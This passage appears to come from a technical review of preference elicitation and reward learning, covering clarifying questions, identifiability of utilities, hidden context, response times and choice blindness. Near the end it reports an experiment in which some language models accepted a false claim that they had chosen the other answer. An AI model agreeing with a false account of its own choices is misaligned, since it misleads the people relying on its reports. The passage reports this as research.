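Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o being more sensitive to noisy answers. For example, one person answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain at least one period after the @ sign, but later accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted they would reject. The person may have meant only that the period was optional, in which case the two answers are consistent and GPT-4o misinterpreted the first. Programs can therefore misinterpret verbal answers as well as clicks.

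Participants also rated how mentally demanding their format was. They generally found the interactive formats less demanding than writing a description, especially judging examples and answering yes-or-no questions. *ProCompNav* (2026), which studies how a navigation system should ask which object the user means, found that people took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer a yes-or-no question and 9.25 seconds to answer an open one. All 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions. In the time it takes to answer one open question, a person can answer about three yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish eight possibilities if there are no errors. An open question has to distinguish more than that to be worth the time, and often it won't, because 89% of the open answers in Korean were three words or shorter. The simulated users in the same work gave much longer answers, so simulations may overstate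 the value of open questions.

### Multiple choice about what a program should do

*Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) deals with attribution in program synthesis, where a tool writes a program from a few examples. In the paper's illustration, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own, and demonstrates this on one photo. Other rules fit the demonstration equally well, such as blurring everyone who isn't smiling.

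Earlier tools would choose another photo and ask Alice to label it. The new tool, Socrates, describes an imaginary photo instead. In it, Alice is blonde, smiling and not on the far left. Person X is smiling and on the far left but isn't blonde, and person Y is blonde but neither smiling nor on the far left. Socrates asks which people should stay unblurred.

| Rule that fits the demonstration | Alice's answer if she wants this rule |
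|---|---|
| Blur everyone except Alice | Only Alice |
| Blur everyone who isn't smiling | Alice and X |
| Blur everyone who isn't blonde | Alice and Y |
| Blur everyone except the person on the far left | None of the above |

One answer is enough to tell all four rules apart. To build such a question, Socrates searches for a situation that is simple to describe and in which as many candidate programs as possible behave differently. It works out what each candidate would do in that situation and sorts the results into at most four groups of roughly equal size. A language model then writes the question in plain English. With four equal groups, any answer eliminates three quarters of the candidates.

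In tests on 157 tasks with a simulated user who always answered correctly, Socrates found the intended program every time. On tasks with tables and structured data files, the earlier methods SampleSy and LearnSy succeeded 77.5% and 76.2% of the time. On image tasks, another earlier method, SmartLabel, succeeded 85.5% of the time. The earlier methods failed mostly because they compare candidate programs on a fixed set of inputs and stop once the remaining candidates produce the same outputs on all of them, even if their outputs would differ on other inputs. Socrates reasons about whole classes of inputs, so its perfect score doesn't come from the multiple-choice format alone.

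A study with 18 computer science students is better evidence about the format. The students knew what each program was supposed to do and answered questions from both kinds of tool.

| Task | Multiple choice: correct | Labelling: correct | Multiple choice: seconds | Labelling: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Structured data files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
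| Photo editing | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Image search | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| Overall | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

Even with the better format, users would give at least one wrong answer in many sessions. Socrates permanently discards any program that conflicts with an answer, and it asked 4.4 questions per task on average. If errors are independent, the chance of four right answers in a row is 61% when each answer is right 88.5% of the time, and 17% when each is right 64.1% of the time. Real users would therefore get the intended program much less often than the simulated user did.

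Labelling in this study meant typing out a table or going through the objects in a photo, which is much more work than clicking thumbs up or down. The results support choosing an answer over producing one, but the study didn't compare words with one-bit reactions. Its questions also had correct answers, unlike questions about taste in posters.

### Wants that are easier to recognise than to describe

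People often describe their own wants badly. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". On the email task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with people's written descriptions than with no information about them, although this difference may be noise. People who wrote about their taste in articles rated their coverage of it 5.3 out of 7, but only 3.9 after they saw the test articles.

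An example can remind people of what they left out. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, showed ten people some generated interfaces and asked what they would keep or change. The participants suggested 332 changes and disagreed about the same parts. For a pie chart of a budget, one person wanted to click through to more detail, another wanted a plain list, and a third had no use for the chart. A program would have struggled to anticipate all these reactions and ask about them.

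But a finished-looking example can also stop people from thinking of alternatives. One participant said after seeing the interface that "nothing better comes to mind". Another said the interface would have felt easier to change if it had used plain boxes. So a poster program might get more useful reactions by showing rough sketches first, at least for questions about layout.

### When the question suggests the answer

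One APE user wrote, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." The question may have uncovered a preference the user already had, or it may have created one by presenting lighting as something worth caring about and offering a few kinds to choose from. Users chose "Other" for only 4.6% of their answers. Wen and colleagues suggest that the options covered what most people wanted, but also that typing an answer may have been too much trouble.

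The wording of a comparison can favour one standard over another. For an experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers looked for questions that might do this. Their candidates included "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" A poster program has a similar choice between asking "Which is more striking?" and "Which would you hang on your wall?"

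Li and colleagues checked whether talking to GPT-4 had changed people's judgments. For each test item, they compared the share of "yes" answers between people who had used GATE and people who had written descriptions, and saw no shift. This is somewhat reassuring, but a comparison of averages would miss questions that push some people towards "yes" and others towards "no".

Questions can also affect how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying earbuds or finding a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two clarifying questions before each recommendation. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement the participant had been given, for example by proposing a two-week wait when the deadline was one week.

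| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted flawed recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied. This was partly justified, because their recommendations were based on the preferences they had just given, while the other group's were based on preferences picked at random. But a recommendation can match someone's preferences and still fail a practical requirement, such as a deadline. People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a flawed recommendation when the flaw was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%).

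A program that learns from these acceptances should allow for this. After questions, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the recommendation was sound by only about 1.5, while a rejection multiplies the odds that it was flawed by 2.0. Without questions, each multiplies the odds by about 1.6. If a user keeps a poster after answering several questions about it, that is weak evidence that the program asked the right questions.

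### Which format suits which task

The evidence for asking questions in words is strongest when the user has a definite requirement that none of the program's outputs meet. If the user wants a dog beside the lighthouse and none of the posters has one, choosing between posters won't reveal it. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, note that this is a known weakness of APPO, a method that improves prompts based on the images a user selects. Its developers say that recovering a missing key element, such as the main object, remains difficult.

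Pranav M R and colleagues trained a language model to ask better questions. They removed details from long descriptions of photos, had the model question a simulated user who knew the full description, and rewarded it for each detail it recovered. With the same number of questions, the trained model recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% for the untrained model. Without any questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its ability to guess.

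In a preregistered study, 76 people then used both models to recreate photos. With the trained model, the images' similarity to the photo rose by 0.016 on a standard measure, compared with 0.0085 with the other model, and people answered 2.81 questions per image rather than 4.90. The questions and answers were longer, but a round took an average of 440 seconds rather than 534. The participants could look at the photo throughout, which makes questions much easier to answer than for someone with only a vague idea of what they want.

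Poor questions can waste the user's time. In one of Li and colleagues' conversations, the questions from Mixtral, an open-weight model, stayed on post-apocalyptic fiction for more than ten turns after the user showed they liked it. When the user asked to talk about running instead, the next question was whether they had read about running as preparation for emergencies.

Open questions have the strongest evidence for learning broad tastes, such as which articles to recommend, though yes-or-no questions are reasonable when users are in a hurry. Multiple choice is well supported for rules with clear consequences, such as how a program should treat duplicate records. Pictures make more sense for visual qualities. APE's labelled pictures suit features that a program can name, while choosing between whole images suits cases like MultiBO's, where the user can't describe what is still wrong. None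 of these experiments compared the two kinds of picture on the same visual task, so it isn't clear which works better when either would do.

A program can also combine formats. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) asks people to choose between two written descriptions, each naming two features. In preliminary tests, two features per option gave the best balance between effort and information. A poster program could ask "a warm drawing or a cool photograph?" without generating either. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest combining their questions with APPO's image selections, though they haven't tested this. The program could ask in words what the picture must include, then show variations to find out how it should look.

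## What unlimited selections still leave open

Some facts about a user's utilities stay hidden however many selections a program collects, even though better questions help it learn faster and more selections average out slips and passing moods. A quantity is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would reveal it. If two different values would produce exactly the same data, the quantity isn't identifiable, because even a perfect learner would have no reason to pick one over the other.

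What choices reveal can depend heavily on what is assumed about the preference behind them. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2018), in *Preference Identification*, imagine a person who always prefers the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. An experimenter asks about pairs of fractions but never about 0 or 1. If the experimenter had the answers for every pair of fractions and knew that the preference had no sudden jumps, they would have to conclude that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of pairs, even a billion, some preference without jumps still fits all the answers and ranks 0 above 1. Assuming that more is never worse solves the problem, but while that is reasonable for money, it is not for warmth in a poster. Even with this assumption, Chambers and colleagues find that utilities are harder to learn than rankings.

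### Zero points and units

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding a constant to both utilities changes nothing. The unit is just as elusive. Suppose choice noise follows a bell curve, with spread s(A) for poster A and s(B) for poster B. The probability of picking A is then

Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 1 with both spreads at 1 gives a probability of 0.76. Doubling the utilities and the spreads doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the probability is still 0.76. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that selections from pairs can detect neither of these changes.

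A program that only has to rank posters can ignore this. It matters if the program has to decide whether the best poster is good enough, or whether an improvement is worth another minute of the user's time. The paper solves this by adding judgements of single outputs against two fixed thresholds. Suppose the program sets "usable" at 0 and "excellent" at 1. If a user calls A excellent 50% of the time and usable 84% of the time, A's utility is 1 and its spread is 1. If the user calls A usable only 69% of the time, the utility is still 1 but the spread is 2. The values 0 and 1 are conventions, like 0 and 100 on the Celsius scale, but the method needs "usable" to mean the same thing each time.

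Habits and inattention are harder to separate from utility. If a user picks A over B 73% of the time, they may value A 1 unit more, value it 5 units more but pay a fifth of the attention the model assumes, or have no preference and tend to click the poster on the left. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice probabilities alone can't separate what people value from how closely they look and what they pick by default. A larger model or a Bayesian prior doesn't help, because the competing explanations fit the data equally well. The result applies to passively collected data. Randomly swapping the two posters would quickly expose a habit of clicking on the left.

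### Reading strength from how often people choose

The relative strength of preferences inferred from pick rates depends on the assumed noise distribution. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pick rate of 75% implies a utility gap of 1.1 and a rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6, so the second preference looks 4.2 times as strong as the first. With normally distributed noise of constant spread, the same two rates make it only 3.4 times as strong.

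Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, consider a version of the model in which the probability of picking A is u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)). In this version, if a user picks A 75% of the time, A is worth three times as much as B, but the utilities could be 3 and 1 or 0.03 and 0.01. These utilities are the exponentials of the usual ones, so both versions fit the data equally well, and no number of selections can show which one gives the right strengths of preference.

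Without an assumption about noise, even the direction of a preference is in doubt. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) gives the example of a person choosing between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 with a probability of 1/20. The person's appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. But the ticket's average utility is about 0.05 higher, because they like it much more than the payment when they are in the mood for risk and only somewhat less when they aren't. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that they prefer the payment.

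### When order is not enough

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that developers who train on comparisons are collecting the wrong kind of data. Suppose a developer can release one of two otherwise identical language models. Model 1 fixes a factual error in the answer to one prompt, and model 2 improves the style of the answer to another. The table shows two developers with different priorities.

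| | Gain from fixing the fact | Gain from better style | Better answer to prompt 1 | Better answer to prompt 2 | Better model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 10 | 1 | Model 1's | Model 2's | Model 1 |
| Second developer | 1 | 10 | Model 1's | Model 2's | Model 2 |

Both developers give the same answers when they compare responses prompt by prompt, so any algorithm that learns only from those answers must recommend the same model to both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. More generally, the theorem shows that no algorithm using only such comparisons can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every possible set of models.

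The theorem concerns one developer's preference, so it doesn't involve disagreement between people. It assumes that the developer can rank all models consistently and that small changes to a model don't cause jumps in its value. It also assumes that the value of changing one answer doesn't depend on the other answers, so a model's total value is a sum over prompts. The comparisons contain no errors, and each is between two answers to the same prompt. The developer must also face a trade-off between two improvements, because if a third model made both, the order of the answers to each prompt would be enough to choose it.

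The theorem allows only comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't rule out learning the strength of a preference from other one-bit answers. Asking the developer "which of these two fixes matters more?" would settle the example with one selection. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that people can also compare whole models, but say that choosing between two chatbots might take a labeller weeks.

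The same gap appears when a program has to take risks. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error ranks the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last. Asking whether they would take the gamble would distinguish the two cases.

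A program that only has to find the best of twenty posters for one request doesn't need to know how strongly the user prefers one to another. It does need to know this when improving the lettering makes the picture worse, or when a bold redraw might ruin a decent draft.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements on chatbot answers, taking about 6–10% longer than they did for comparisons alone. When one answer to a question about data structures was only the error code "#NAME?", a labeller valued the improvement at 6.34. For two reasonable answers about the nuclear family, the figure was 0.13.

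In the most direct test, labellers said which of two models they preferred overall, and the models differed on only three prompts to keep the question manageable. Across 401 cases, a method trained on the payments favoured the model labellers preferred 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for a standard method trained on comparisons. This is good evidence that stated payments, though noisy, contain useful information about strength of preference.

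The results from full training are weaker. On new pairs of answers, both methods favoured the preferred answer about half the time (51.6% with payments and 51.1% without). Giving more weight to pairs with higher payments raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On differences of style, the payment method did worse, at 55.6% against 66.7%. This pattern fits the theory, since the method is supposed to sacrifice small improvements for big ones. But with overall accuracy so close to chance, neither model had learned much about the labellers' preferences.

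The payments were also hypothetical, and the same sum is worth more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's figures by the spread of those figures to make them comparable across labellers. This corrects for labellers who name large sums out of habit, but it also removes the difference between those who care a great deal about the answers and those who hardly care.

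A program can identify the scale of utilities without using money. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that known margins of preference strength, which someone still has to supply, can make the scale identifiable, for example when the data include all three pairs among three answers.

### One strategy for many requests

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about *post-training*, the stage in which developers adjust a language model already trained on a large body of text. They treat the model as a fixed set of strategies plus a rule that assigns each request to one of them. The rule can't tell every request apart from every other, so many requests must share a strategy.

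The example below follows one of theirs, with numbers filled in. Three requests must share a single strategy.

| Strategy | Value on request 1 | Value on request 2 | Value on request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Z | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Z is the best choice overall but comes second on every request. The usual way of learning from comparisons picks X, which wins two requests out of three. If Z were worth only 0.1 on each request, every comparison would come out the same, but X would be the best choice.

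The theorem is that, for any such model and any training algorithm, some set of utilities makes the result fall far short of the best achievable, even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. The shortfall can be a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so with 100 times as many strategies, this guaranteed worst case becomes about ten times as bad. Noise doesn't necessarily help. If choices follow the version of Bradley-Terry that uses ratios of utilities, the factor grows in proportion to the number of strategies.

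These are worst cases, so they don't show how often developers run into the problem. Zhao and colleagues argue that developers do run into it when they train models to reason. A model that backtracks to check its work solves more problems overall, but on any problem it would have solved anyway, the checking looks unnecessary. For each of 50 questions, the researchers paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that didn't. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, chose the direct answer in a large majority of pairs. The experiment shows that comparisons can penalise a useful habit, though human labellers might have chosen differently.

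A small number of judgements about strength of preference can prevent the worst losses. The number needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues suggest that flagging especially bad answers could be one way to collect these judgements, but designing them to reflect people's real utilities is still an open problem.

### Hidden context

Many requests can also look like one because the program didn't record what made them different. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing facts *hidden context*, which includes who made the selection, on what day and by what standard.

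Suppose a user asks for lighthouse posters many times. For 60% of the requests, the poster is for a child's bedroom, and for the rest it is for a tourism campaign that needs to show people enjoying the coast. The program stores only the request and the user's selection.

| Occasion | Share of occasions | Worth of A | Worth of B | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child's bedroom | 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
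| Tourism campaign | 40% | 0 | 10 | B |
| Average | – | 0.6 | 4.0 | A 60% of the time |

The Bradley-Terry model fits the 60% pick rate with a gap of 0.41 in A's favour, so the program ranks A first, although B is worth far more on average. Collecting more selections only reduces the uncertainty around 0.41. If B were worth 1 to the campaign instead of 10, the selections would be identical, but B's average would be 0.4 and A would be the right choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, no fixed rule for turning comparisons into utilities can always rank options by their average utility, even with unlimited data.

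They also prove that if every pair comes up equally often, the utilities fitted by the usual method instead rank options by their *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its chance of beating another option, averaged over all the others.

The ranking of A and B therefore depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose the program adds poster C, a slightly worse copy of B that always loses to B. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average is 0.60. B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its average is 0.70. The fitted model now ranks B above A, although the user's choices between those two haven't changed. This happens to be the better ranking, but the model produces it only because the program added C.

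The usual method does recover the order of average utilities if the hidden context affects every option in the same way, for example by adding random variation of the same size to each. The lighthouse case violates this condition because the occasion changes B's worth by 10 and A's by only 1. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Training on users' selections makes the assistant mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but greatly harms the others.

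Average utility isn't always the right goal. When one user chooses posters for different occasions, it is natural to add up what the posters are worth to them. When the hidden context is who made the selection, adding up requires putting different people's utilities on a common scale. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that serving the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count gives extreme utilities less weight, which hurts the low-income students but would protect everyone else from a small group with very strong and harmful wishes.

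### Detecting what the data leave out

The simplest remedy is to record the context, which here is what the poster is for. The poster program can then deliver A for the bedroom and B for the campaign. The average worth is 4.6, compared with 4.0 for always delivering B and 0.6 for always delivering A. The program doesn't need a measure of how strong the preferences are, because it no longer has to choose one poster for both occasions.

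A program may still be able to detect the effects of context that nobody recorded. The method of Siththaranjan and colleagues estimates a range of utilities for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. The answers themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The lower combined figure indicated that something was missing, even though the method used no information about which standard each labeller had followed.

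They then used the estimated ranges to make the scoring more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary scoring model trained on all the data preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. A version of their method that scored each answer by the bottom of its range did so 13.4% of the time. It picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts 66.2% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This caution helps when a disputed answer is likely to be dangerous. It could backfire in the lighthouse case, because poster B's worth varies most.

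Larger menus can reveal some things that pairs can't. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between pairs can't show whether two options' utilities rise and fall together, such as whether the occasions that suit B also suit C, so it uses choices of the best of three options instead. A program may therefore be able to learn from a user's picks in a grid which posters serve the same purpose, as well as which one the user likes.

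### What response times add

A program can also record how long each selection took. People generally decide faster when one option is much better than the other and slower when the two are close. The time could therefore indicate how strong a preference is, which the click alone doesn't show, without any extra effort from the user.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can replace assumptions about the shape of the noise. They assume only that a larger difference in utility at the moment of choice leads to a faster decision. To apply their test, an analyst counts how many picks each option received within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If A has at least as many picks as B at every cut-off, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's.

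In the lighthouse case, the campaign selections would be quick because B is so much better for that purpose. B would lead at the early cut-offs, so A would fail the test even though it gets 60% of the picks. B would fail too, because it falls behind in the end. The program would avoid the mistake but still couldn't determine which poster is worth more.

Getting a number for strength takes a more specific theory. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates evidence until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility gap d, with random fluctuations along the way. If the boundaries are a distance a from the starting point, then

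P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average time = a × tanh(ad) / d

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with d multiplied by 2a. The table sets a to 1 and shows what happens as the preference gets stronger.

| Gap d | Chance of picking the better option | Average time, in the model's units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |

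A gap of 2 is very hard to tell from a gap of 4 using choices alone, because the user picks the worse option only about once in 56 choices at a gap of 2 and once in 3,000 at a gap of 4. But the average time to choose is half as long at the larger gap, and a program could detect that difference after far fewer choices. When preferences are weak, the time changes little, and the choices carry most of the information.

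Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the drift-diffusion model to learn utilities from choices and response times together. They prove that when utility is a weighted sum of features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while the error of their method grows much more slowly. Their method also estimated utilities more accurately than a choice-only method in a test on pairs of generated images from the Pick-a-Pic dataset. However, they took the true utilities from an existing scoring model and simulated both the choices and the times with the drift-diffusion model, so the test shows only that the method works if people decide as it assumes.

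Response times might even help with hidden context. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proves that choices and response times together can reveal the average preference of a group of anonymous people who disagree. If this worked in the lighthouse case, the program would learn that B is worth 3.4 more on average. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a related result about adapting to new people, which choices alone don't always allow. Both results depend on the drift-diffusion model, and standard datasets for training language models don't yet include response times.

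### Why a fast click is ambiguous

A slow selection can mean that the options were close, that the text was long or that the person was interrupted. Careful people also take longer, which the drift-diffusion model represents with a larger threshold a. Someone with a = 2 and a gap of 2 picks the better option 99.97% of the time, while someone with a = 1 and no preference picks at random, but both take an average time of 1.00.

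*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) is designed to avoid this problem by ranking each person's selections separately, from fastest to slowest. It assumes that faster selections reflect larger utility gaps. In simulations where some people were faster than others, it matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy with 61–83% as much data.

The researchers applied the method to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers from language models, and found that real response times weren't a useful sign of preference strength. They suggest this is because the annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and explain it, so the recorded time included much more than the decision. Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was much more useful. A model that used it scored 3.0 points higher on a separate test of reward models and matched the ordinary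 model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. The annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Agreement between annotators can't help a program with one user. Response times may work better for posters than for text, since people can take in two pictures quickly and reading speed hardly matters. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat the time needed to take in the options as constant for images, while for language it can depend on the text. But their image experiment used simulated times, so it doesn't show whether real ones are too noisy to use.

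Quick choices can also come from habit or impulse, like reaching for the large bag of Doritos in the smart pantry example. A program that treats every fast click as a strong preference would give those choices extra weight.

### What people think they are comparing

All of these methods assume that what the user is judging is known. Suppose a user sees two unfinished posters, a rough sketch with a striking composition and a polished picture with a dull one, and picks the sketch. They probably like rough drawings if they were judging the drafts as they stand, but if they were judging which draft could become the better poster, they may want the composition and expect the program to clean up the lines. The same selection leads to different utilities and different next drafts, depending on what the user was judging.

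Knox and colleagues studied how people choose between short clips of an agent moving through an environment. They propose that people prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best it could have done. The usual assumption is that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher total so far, because the scrape lowers the second's reward, but the second has less regret and most people would presumably prefer it.

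To test the idea, the researchers taught people recruited online to play a delivery game, then asked them to compare clips of the van. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average error score of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The rewards it inferred also led to near-optimal driving more often when there was little data, though both models did well with large amounts.

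The assumption about what people compare also affects what their choices can reveal. If people compare total reward, adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change their choices between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the best behaviour. An agent that loses 1 point per step scores highest by reaching its goal quickly, while one that gains 1 point per step scores highest by never reaching it. Similarly, a poster program that wrongly counts each round of revision as a gain could keep offering new drafts to a user who wants to be finished. Knox and colleagues prove that if people compare regret, unlimited comparisons reveal the best behaviour.

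That result requires people to recognise the best course of action when they see it, which is hard to do from a rough sketch. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the outcome or the quality of the decisions, so the poster program could ask "which would you use as it is?" or "which should I keep working on?"

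## Whether a stable preference lies behind the selection

The methods described so far mostly treat a selection as a noisy report of utilities the user already had. Many psychologists think people often form part of a preference while choosing, from whatever the options and the question bring to their attention.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this view to the human judgments that developers use to train language models. It distinguishes a *constructed preference*, which a person forms on the spot from real considerations, from a *non-attitude*, an answer given by someone who has no opinion but has to choose. A settled preference should stay the same after a delay and under different wording, and it should predict what the person does later. People sometimes choose one option and then rate the other higher, which is a classic sign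 of a constructed preference.

### Stockings and swapped faces

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) traces the doubt about stable preferences to a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. People compared four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice.

Identical stockings can't differ in utility, so something else must have determined the choice. The result shows that people can overlook an influence on their choice, but it doesn't show how much position matters when the options differ. The favoured position also varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several studies in which people favoured the middle instead, including some with pictures and graphic posters. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), sceptics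 have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, so the stockings don't show that people are wrong about how they decide.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested whether people notice when the option they chose is swapped for the one they rejected. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at once on only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. Others gave reasons that could only apply to the face they had chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the failure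 to notice *choice blindness*.

### Swapped answers from a chatbot

Wu repeated the trick with the kind of comparison that developers use to train chatbots. Fifty people recruited online each read 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. Ten of these choices were each followed by a new page that showed a single answer and asked the participant to justify choosing it. On four of the ten pages, the answer shown was the one the participant had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

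Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected. Language models then sorted the justifications by which answer they described, with manual checks.

| What the justification referred to | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the participant had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
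| Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | 35.5% |

In one case, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

That example isn't typical. Of the 111 justifications that Wu could trace to one answer or the other, 62% described the answer the participant had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen. These people seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing that the text on the screen didn't match. Some participants may also have noticed a swap and said nothing. Afterwards, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, and nine people described it even though they hadn't objected to any swap.

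The participants' original choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs 56.1% of the time. The researchers who built the dataset agreed with their own annotators about 63% of the time. Both figures are low, but they measure agreement between different people, who can disagree even if each person's tastes are stable.

### What an unnoticed swap shows

To catch a swap, a person has to remember the chosen answer, compare it with the page, and trust their memory enough to object. Someone with a firm preference can fail at any of these steps. Choice blindness is therefore good evidence that people keep a weak record of their choices, but it does little to show that the choices were arbitrary. Johansson and colleagues say that their experiment supports no conclusions about the mechanism. They also found that people with two or five seconds to decide picked much the same faces overall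 as people with unlimited time, which would be surprising if the choices depended mainly on what came to mind in the moment.

Wu's tests on language models suggest the same thing. Fifteen models chose between answers, and a follow-up message then calmly thanked each model for choosing the other one. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time when their earlier reasons were still in the conversation. When the models had at first given only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The people in the swap experiment had no notes of their reasons either. The two versions of Wu's test differed mainly in how much the model had written down, so the detection rate can't be a simple measure of how firm a choice is.

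The 91% also isn't an error rate for training data, because a system that collects selections records the click, which came before the swap. But the experiment does undermine any explanation that a program collects afterwards. A user who would defend a poster they rejected might just as easily confirm a wrong guess about why they picked A, much as the film viewers endorsed summaries that didn't predict their choices any better.

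Wu cites later work that offers a better argument for construction. After some of these tricks, people's subsequent choices followed the faces they wrongly believed they had picked. If a false belief about a past choice can change a preference, a true one probably can too. So a poster program that displays "You like hand-drawn images" may help cause the user to like them.

### How many wrong labels a model can absorb

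Wu also tested how a reward model changes when many of its labels are wrong. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of answers, then trained models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The *reward margin* is how far a model scores the preferred answer above the rejected one, on average. It fell by half when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

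In the smaller model, accuracy (the share of test pairs on which the preferred answer scored higher) fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance only at 50%.

The Bradley-Terry model explains most of this pattern. If people pick A over B with probability p, and a share s of the labels is reversed, the data record A as the winner with probability

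(1 − s)p + s(1 − p) = 0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

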